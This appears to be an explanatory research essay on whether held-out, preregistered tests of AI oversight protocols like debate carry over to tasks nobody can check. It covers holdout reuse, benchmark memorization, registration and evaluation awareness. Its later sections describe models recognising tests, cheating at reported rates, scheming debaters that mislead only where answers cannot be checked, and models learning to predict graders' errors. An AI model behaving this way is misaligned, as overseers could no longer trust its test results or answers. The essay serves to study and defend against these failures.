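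In practice, a new family costs more than a few extra questions, because someone has to find it, check the answer key and confirm that it meets the entry conditions. If adding a family costs as much as running c questions, the most efficient number of questions per family is

n = (σ/τ) × √c

With c = 400, this gives 6.25 × 20 = 125 questions per family. A team that already has that many should spend any additional money on another family.

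This assumes that the team knows τ, which it can't estimate well from a few families. If the gains in five families have a standard deviation of 8, the true τ could be anywhere from about 5 to 23. The team would have to test many families to show that τ is close to zero, in which case the protocol would work about equally well everywhere and only the total number of questions would matter.

### How a held-out set wears out

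These calculations assume that the team freezes the protocol and tests it once. They no longer hold if the team revises the protocol and reuses the same questions.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, used pure noise to show how reusing a holdout set can lead to overfitting. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Their simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier in which 500 of them voted. It scored over 63% on the holdout set, even though the analyst had used that set only to check individual attributes, as a careful person might.

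Someone who sees only the scores can do similar damage. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes an attack whose gain grows with the square root of the ratio of submissions to test questions. One version is to submit many sets of random answers, reverse the sets that score below 50%, and take a majority vote on each question. With 100 submissions on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the vote is right on about 60% of them. The Anthropic agents exploited the same weakness when they changed one answer at a time and watched the score.

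Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout, in which software controls access to the test set. Their main version, Thresholdout, works like this:

1. The analyst develops a model on the training set and asks how well it does.
2. The software compares its average scores on the training and holdout sets.
3. If the difference is below a slightly randomized threshold, the software returns the training score. The analyst learns only that the two are close.
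4. If the difference is larger, the software returns the holdout score with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the software stops answering.

If the holdout examples are independent draws from one population, then with high probability every answer Thresholdout gives is close to the population's true average, even when the analyst chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers. The number of queries can be exponential in the size of the holdout set, as long as few of them overfit. In the experiment with random data, Thresholdout prevented the false result.

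However, the guarantee requires a very large holdout set. The theorem's formulas give a size of about 5.5 million questions for 100 queries, a margin of 5 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one overfitted query. Dwork and colleagues don't intend the proof's settings for direct use. Their experiment used looser settings and worked with 10,000 examples, but without the guarantee.

For oversight protocols, the bigger limitation is that the guarantee covers only new questions from the same population. A reusable holdout of mathematics questions would keep the team's estimate for mathematics accurate even as the protocol became more specialized in mathematics. To protect a conclusion about new families, each example in the holdout set would have to be a whole family, and a dozen families is far too few.

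### Simpler remedies

A team can limit how much it learns from each test. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a holdout that returns only yes or no. It is meant for researchers who look for findings in other data and want to confirm one before publishing it.

Dwork and colleagues give a simple argument for why this helps. If the earlier answers could have taken h different forms, seeing them can raise the chance of a false pass by at most a factor of h. Nine earlier scores, each rounded to a whole percentage, could have taken about 10¹⁸ forms, so the argument guarantees no protection. But if an outsider says only "not yet" until the protocol passes, there is just one possible history before each attempt. The chance of a false pass in ten attempts is then at most ten times the chance in one.

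Unlike Thresholdout, this works with a small number of families. The rule in the specimen registration requires at least 10 successes on 12 random families, so a protocol that succeeds on half of all families has a 1.9% chance of passing. If an outsider reused the same 12 hidden families for ten attempts, the chance of at least one such pass could rise to 19%. Requiring 11 successes would keep it below 3.2%. The team could not see any scores or transcripts from the hidden families, which would be frustrating but would keep those families usable.

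The other remedy is to retire test sets after use. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, recommends keeping several test sets for a series of competitions and turning the old one into a validation set after each round. This is the safest method, and it lets the team study its failures in detail. However, 40 held-out families would last only four rounds at 10 per round.

### How bad is reuse in practice?

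The attacks described above show what someone could do with the scores, but researchers who change a network's design or reword a debate prompt have much less control than an attacker over which answers change.

Image recognition provides a natural test because researchers have used the same test images for years. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) notes that researchers had reported hundreds of results on the 50,000 test images of the ImageNet competition. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new test sets that researchers built for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 11–14% on ImageNet and 3–15% on CIFAR-10, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Each point of improvement on the old images corresponded to more than a point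 on the new ones. The later models therefore lost the least accuracy, whereas overfitting to the old images should have made them lose the most.

In 2019, Roelofs and colleagues also examined about a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle, using fresh test data from the organizers. According to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), they found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

These studies compare whatever models people had built. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, ran a controlled experiment that can show cause and effect. In each run, they trained 30 versions of a model with different settings, then picked one by validation score and one by test score. Only the data used for picking differed, so it caused any difference in the results. Across 36,000 trained models, picking by test score inflated the results. But on CIFAR-10,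 both methods picked the same version in nearly half of the runs. In 20 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset reported in the main paper, the average inflation was smaller than the usual variation between runs. Rankings barely changed when every model got the same treatment.

That is reassuring, with some qualifications. Variation between runs averages out over many studies, but this inflation doesn't, because it always favours the tuned method. Fregonara and colleagues also agree that it is unfair to compare a model tuned on the test set with one that wasn't. They tried only 30 random settings at a time, whereas a team that reads transcripts between versions learns much more from each test. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no overfitting from the search for settings in about 60% of tuning runs, so the other 40% had some.

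Reusing test questions seems to do less harm than the theory allows. But even a small change in population can do a lot of harm. In the ImageNet result, the researchers tried to copy the original procedure exactly, and accuracy still dropped by more than a tenth. Moving from stories to mathematics is a far bigger change, so holding out families probably matters more than guarding against question reuse.

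Selection has larger effects when developers choose which results to publish. In a simulation of Chatbot Arena by Singh and colleagues, privately testing 10 variants and publishing the best raised the top score by about 100 points. Luck alone probably doesn't explain a gain that large, since identical models that Singh's team submitted to the real leaderboard differed by only 17 points. The simulated variants presumably also differed in quality, so part of the gain would be real.

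### Families that are familiar to the model

Holding out a family hides it only from the designers. The models may have seen its questions in training, so the result can be misleading even if the team froze its protocol without ever looking at the family.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks based on problems users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A model has to write code that passes hidden tests. AI companies used it widely from August 2024, but in February 2026 OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* explained why the company had stopped reporting scores. Every frontier model OpenAI examined could recall the original human-written fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered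 the parameter from a release of the software.

Many of the tests were also faulty. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59% of them. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so a model that solved all the others would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. Over eight months, the best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, some of which had tests that accepted incomplete solutions. SWE-Bench Pro shared a weakness with its predecessor because both took tasks and tests from the history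 of existing software projects.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) provides more direct evidence of memorization. The researchers gave four base models (models trained to continue text, with little further training) a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test set, with the answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It also reproduced 35% of the main set of GPQA, which several debate studies use. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval, 1% of GSM8K and none of the main GPQA set.

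The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every reproduced question as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last, while DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points. This adjustment is harsh, because a model might have solved some of those questions anyway. But the researchers counted only exact matches, so they would have missed questions that a model had memorized less precisely.

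Memorization could bias a debate experiment in either direction. If the judge has memorized the answers, it doesn't need help, so debate will appear useless. If only the critic has memorized them, debate will look better than it is. Suppose the critic has memorized 35% of the questions in a family, and debate gains 12 points on those questions but 2 points on the rest. The measured gain is 0.35 × 12 + 0.65 × 2 = 5.5 points. That would meet a registered prediction of 5 points, although the gain on the other questions is only 2.

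Teams can check for overfitting by writing new questions that match the old ones, as Zhang and colleagues did in 2024 with GSM1k, a counterpart to GSM8K. They can also alter existing tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated a test of this kind with 89 programming tasks, and the success rate of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open model, fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop could be due to the altered tasks being harder rather than to memorization.

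Writing the tasks after the models have finished training is the better safeguard. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that three frontier models were much worse at guessing a missing answer option on newly generated problems than on existing benchmarks. The outsiders who choose held-out families could require that every question be newer than the models, or at least unpublished.

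### Has registration worked in other sciences?

Registration should reduce selective reporting, which should lower the share of positive results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for this fall in 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of 25 (8%) from 2000 onwards.

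None of the earlier trials were registered in advance and all of the later ones were, so we can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which made it harder to show that a new treatment helped, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design doesn't allow causal conclusions. But they found that 12 of the 25 registered trials showed a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. Without a declared main outcome, almost half of the registered trials might have been reported as successes, which makes it plausible that registration explains part of the change.

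Psychology shows a similar contrast. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers and found that the data supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. This comparison doesn't establish causation either, because researchers choose the format and may use it for riskier hypotheses. Registered reports also prevent journals from rejecting studies for negative results, so the difference doesn't show what registration alone would achieve.

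In economics, registration alone seems to achieve little. In *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2022) looked for signs of p-hacking (adjusting an analysis until the result is significant) and found significantly less of it in registered trials with a complete analysis plan. In the journal version, which covers trials in 15 leading economics journals, they found no evidence that registration by itself reduces p-hacking. They noted that many registrations have no analysis plan or too little detail to constrain the researchers. Careful researchers may be more likely to write complete plans, so the plans may not have caused the difference. The result is still a good reason for a team testing debate to register its prompts, baseline and exclusion rules as well as its hypothesis.

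Even detailed plans don't help if nobody compares them with the published paper. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. The trial papers correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes without saying they were new. The audit had no unregistered trials for comparison, so it shows how often researchers departed from their plans but not whether registration helped.

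Goldacre and colleagues found discrepancies that called for a correction in 58 of the 67 trials. They wrote to the journals about all 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters. Two of the five journals rejected every letter, although all five had endorsed the reporting rules that the papers broke. Each trial took between one and seven hours to check. Experiments in which models debate each other should be easier to audit, because software can compare the registered prompts, model versions and exclusion rules with the ones the team used.

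## Can a held-out test say anything about tasks nobody can check?

Even a long, clean record on held-out families covers only tasks that somebody can check. Using it as evidence about other tasks takes an argument like this:

1. The protocol works on held-out task families that people can check.
2. The tasks nobody can check resemble those families in the respects that decide whether the protocol works.
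3. So the protocol will probably work on those tasks too.

Holding out families and registering predictions make the first premise much more credible but add almost no support for the second, because a family without ground truth can't be part of the test. Suppose a company wants to settle many questions by debate, and nobody can check 30% of them. Even if extensive testing shows that debate fails on at most 5% of the checkable questions, its overall failure rate could be as high as 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 100% = 33.5%. More tests of the same kind could lower that upper bound by at most 3.5 points, the part that comes from checkable questions.

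Tests on checkable task families can indirectly support the claim that uncheckable tasks resemble them, by showing what a protocol depends on. For example, if registered tests confirmed Elasky and colleagues' condition about critics and judges, researchers could ask whether an uncheckable task meets it. Without an answer key, though, they could check only the half of the condition that concerns whether the judge tests the critic's claims.

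### Harder tasks, or just different ones?

Ansh Radhakrishnan doubts that difficulty rises steadily from tasks people can do, to tasks they can check but not do, to tasks they can neither do nor check. Cryptography, for example, may be as hard as alignment research even though people are better at checking it. If so, a protocol that works on cryptography needs to generalize to another subject (domain generalization) to work on alignment research, but not to harder tasks (difficulty generalization). Radhakrishnan expects domain generalization to be easier, and to be enough to solve most of the problems in establishing that transformative AI is safe. Difficulty generalization would probably become necessary only later, after much more progress on safety.

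Radhakrishnan offers this as an intuition and admits to not knowing cryptography well. The two fields do have something important in common, since both require designs that hold up against an intelligent opponent. But they differ in ways that matter to a judge:

| | Designing a cryptographic protocol | Judging whether an AI system has a hidden objective |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as failure | Usually precise, such as a forged signature | Open to disagreement among experts |
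| Demonstrating a failure | Anyone can run a working attack | The failure may appear only in real use |
| Arguing for success | Proofs from stated assumptions, and failed attacks | Many experiments of uncertain relevance |
| Trial and error | Researchers can invite attacks before anyone relies on the design | Researchers can't safely let the system do serious harm |

Debate suits a field like cryptography, where a critic can end an argument by producing a working attack. Success there would be good evidence about other technical work where flaws can be demonstrated, including the parts of alignment research that consist of proofs or code, but much weaker evidence about the judgements in the right-hand column. Even in cryptography, ground truth is one-sided, because a design that nobody has broken may still be insecure.

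Radhakrishnan partly anticipated this problem. Moving from cryptography to population ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people, would probably be harder than moving to more difficult tasks. Radhakrishnan expects safety work to be more like another branch of computer science, so the optimistic case depends on how much of that work is technical rather than a matter of judgement.

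Experiments on training models give little support to the idea that generalizing across domains is easier than generalizing to harder problems. When Lin and colleagues trained small models only on simpler planning problems, every method except plain fine-tuning on final answers also improved results on harder ones. They got less transfer between different ways of writing the same problem, although rewriting a problem is not the same as changing the subject. Kordi and colleagues found limited transfer between difficulty levels, which suggests that neither kind of generalization is dependable. Because people and models find different questions hard, "as hard as alignment research" could also mean different things for the debaters and for a human judge.

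Training on checkable tasks carries over partly to open-ended ones. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each and measured how often another model preferred their replies to a reference model's. The rate rose from 4% to 30% after training on mathematics with automatically checked answers, and to 61% after training on conversations scored by a model of human preferences. A model of the same size trained on 46 times as many checkable questions also reached only 30%. Because these scores reflect a model judge's preferences, they can't show whether answers are right on questions where judges tend to be wrong.

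### When human judgement is the problem

Bowkis and colleagues argue that many important tasks differ in kind from the checkable ones. They distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, which don't. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those where human judgement is systematically flawed. They think these tasks could produce misleading safety assessments even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the work.

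Held-out task families tend to leave out tasks nobody can check, because a family qualifies only if somebody can establish the right answers. Sandwiching comes closest to testing such tasks, but experts can correct only the mistakes their field already understands. A test on medical questions can show whether debate helps people avoid mistakes that doctors recognise, but it can't show whether debate would help with a mistake that doctors also make.

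Evidence is also hard to combine when studies share an assumption. Say ten studies each report a result that is twice as likely if a new AI system is honest as if it is scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own objective. Starting from even odds, ten independent studies would bring the odds to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1 in favor of honesty, a 0.1% chance of scheming. If all ten rely on the same doubtful assumption about how models work, they might be worth little more than one study, leaving about a 33% chance of scheming. Each study could be sound within its stated uncertainty, so a judge examining any one of them would find no mistake. A critic could point out the shared assumption, but the judge would still have to decide how much it matters. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that debate and similar protocols have no satisfactory way of combining such evidence.

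Researchers can build checkable tasks with this feature. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing whether AI agents can make predictions about sets of correlated events. If debate failed at this, researchers would have little reason to trust it with a safety assessment. Success would remove one objection, but not the one about errors that people share.

A protocol may also face mistakes in use that are harder to catch than those it faced in testing. When developers train a model to win people's approval, the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. A debate protocol that caught 90% of mistakes before such training might catch far fewer afterwards, and nobody could measure the drop on a task whose answers can't be checked.

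Bowkis and colleagues list three claims that have to be true before developers can rely on training a model on a substitute task. They apply equally well to testing a protocol on one:

| Claim | Can a held-out family test it? |
|---|---|
| Success on the substitute reliably indicates success on the real task | Only by analogy, using two checkable tasks |
| That link survives the move to real use | Only by analogy |
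| Performance itself survives the move to real use | Yes for checkable tasks, if researchers keep scoring them; no for the real task |

Bowkis and colleagues worry less about the move to deployment, partly because developers can keep training on data from it. The link between the substitute task and the real one is harder to establish. A team could treat law as if it were uncheckable, predict debate's result there from its results on mathematics, and then check the prediction against the known answers. Many correct predictions would show that the team understands how debate transfers between checkable subjects. The team would still need a reason to think this understanding applies to uncheckable ones.

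### Models that can tell what people will check

Extending results from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones also assumes that models behave the same way on both. Models can often distinguish tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models it studied represented test prompts and real-use prompts differently internally. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

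Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that telling models they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them what it measured changed their results substantially. All six models in that study behaved less safely in evaluations than in comparable real use, whereas the usual worry is that models behave more safely when tested. The effect also varies between models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick and tentative experiment that added one line saying the task was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's only fell from 57% to 53%.

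For oversight, it matters more whether a model can tell that people will check a particular answer. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, found that an OpenAI model reasoned more about grading and monitoring as its capabilities training went on. In one example, a model that had been told not to use code considered whether anyone would know, noted that its code use would be visible, and decided to comply. A model that reasons this way might behave differently when it expects no check.

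Keeping the held-out families secret from the protocol's designers does not stop the model from recognising a checkable question. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train and evaluate them*, Cam (2026) suggests removing details of particular evaluations and oversight methods from training data so that the model does not learn them. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes tests based on real conversations from an earlier deployment, which should look less artificial.

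Both approaches could make tests harder to recognise, but neither hides whether a question has a checkable answer. A model can predict that somebody will run the program if it is asked to find a bug, but that nobody will be able to check its answer for some time if it is asked whether its successor is safe. A debater could therefore argue honestly about the bug and misleadingly about the successor, and so pass every held-out test. The studies above looked at agents and safety evaluations, not debates, so they don't show how likely this is.

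Radhakrishnan suggests a separate test for scheming models. One team would produce copies of the model that try to undermine the protocol, and the protocol's designers would have to show that it still works. The test doesn't assume that debaters behave well, but it still needs tasks with ground truth. It could therefore show that a judge withstands dishonest debaters on mathematics, but not that the same judge would withstand them in a safety assessment.

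### Learning what the graders will believe

A model can also go wrong without scheming. If developers train it on many families of checkable tasks, it may learn to give correct answers, or to give answers that graders will believe after their checks. Both lead to the same answers wherever the graders are right.

When graders make predictable errors, a model that predicts their answers scores higher than one that gives true answers. If 4% of an answer key is wrong in ways a model can predict, a model that always gives the true answer scores 96%, while one that predicts the key scores 100%. Cross-validation across several task families would favour the model that predicts the key, as long as it could predict the errors in each family. On a task nobody can check, that model would give whatever answer the experts would find convincing.

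The risk is smaller when researchers only choose among a few debate prompts, because this leaves far less room than training does to fit the graders' habits. Researchers could also test for the problem directly by including questions whose published answers experts have since corrected. A model that confidently gives the old, wrong answer may have learned to predict the graders, although it may also just share their mistake. This test works only if the correction is too recent to be in the training data.

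### Answers that arrive later

Some questions have no known answer when the judge gives a verdict but get one later. A team can freeze its protocol, record the verdicts and check them once the answers are known.

| Source of later answers | What it adds | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Research completed after the models' training data ends | The models can't have memorized the result | Experts already know the answer |
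| Forecasts of events or experiments | Nobody knows the answer when the judge decides | Each outcome provides little information |
| Open problems that someone later solves | Experts may have been unable to judge the answer at the time | The problems that get solved are probably the easier ones |

Completed research involves some of the same difficult judgements as alignment research. For example, judges could read notes written before a project was finished, hear two models argue about which explanation will hold up, and choose an explanation. The team would then compare the judges' choices with the final result. Bowkis and colleagues suggest varying how people and AI agents work together on such projects, to see which arrangements reproduce the correct results.

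Forecasts are even better protected against tuning, because even the outsiders who choose the questions don't know the answers. They are also scored against what happens rather than what graders believe at the time. But a good forecast can still turn out wrong. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. If each event has a 70% chance of happening, a judge who says 70% every time will average 0.21 and one who says 60% will average 0.22. A team would need about 660 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more if the events were related. If the questions took two years to resolve, developers might have replaced the tested models by the time the results came in.

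A scheming model could still detect that a forecast will have an answer next month. It would have more trouble with open problems, because nobody knows in advance which ones will be solved. A team could have judges assess proposed answers to 500 open problems, then score their assessments of the 20 or so that are later solved. A model that misled the judges only when it wouldn't be caught would have to guess which 20. But those 20 wouldn't be a random sample of the 500, and their answers could evidently be checked eventually.

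Researchers can therefore use answers that arrive later to test protocols also on questions that people can't check yet but eventually will. These can include difficult forecasts, disputed scientific explanations and some research that no current expert can assess. Researchers can also use these answers to test how well a protocol handles correlated evidence.

They help much less with determining whether an AI system has a hidden objective. Judges could predict how the system will do on next month's honesty tests, but the results would show only how it did on those tests. Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about training, where learning to predict the results of honesty tests is useful only if the tests measure honesty. If the objective would affect the system's behaviour only when it had a real opportunity to do serious harm, observing the outcome would mean giving it that opportunity.
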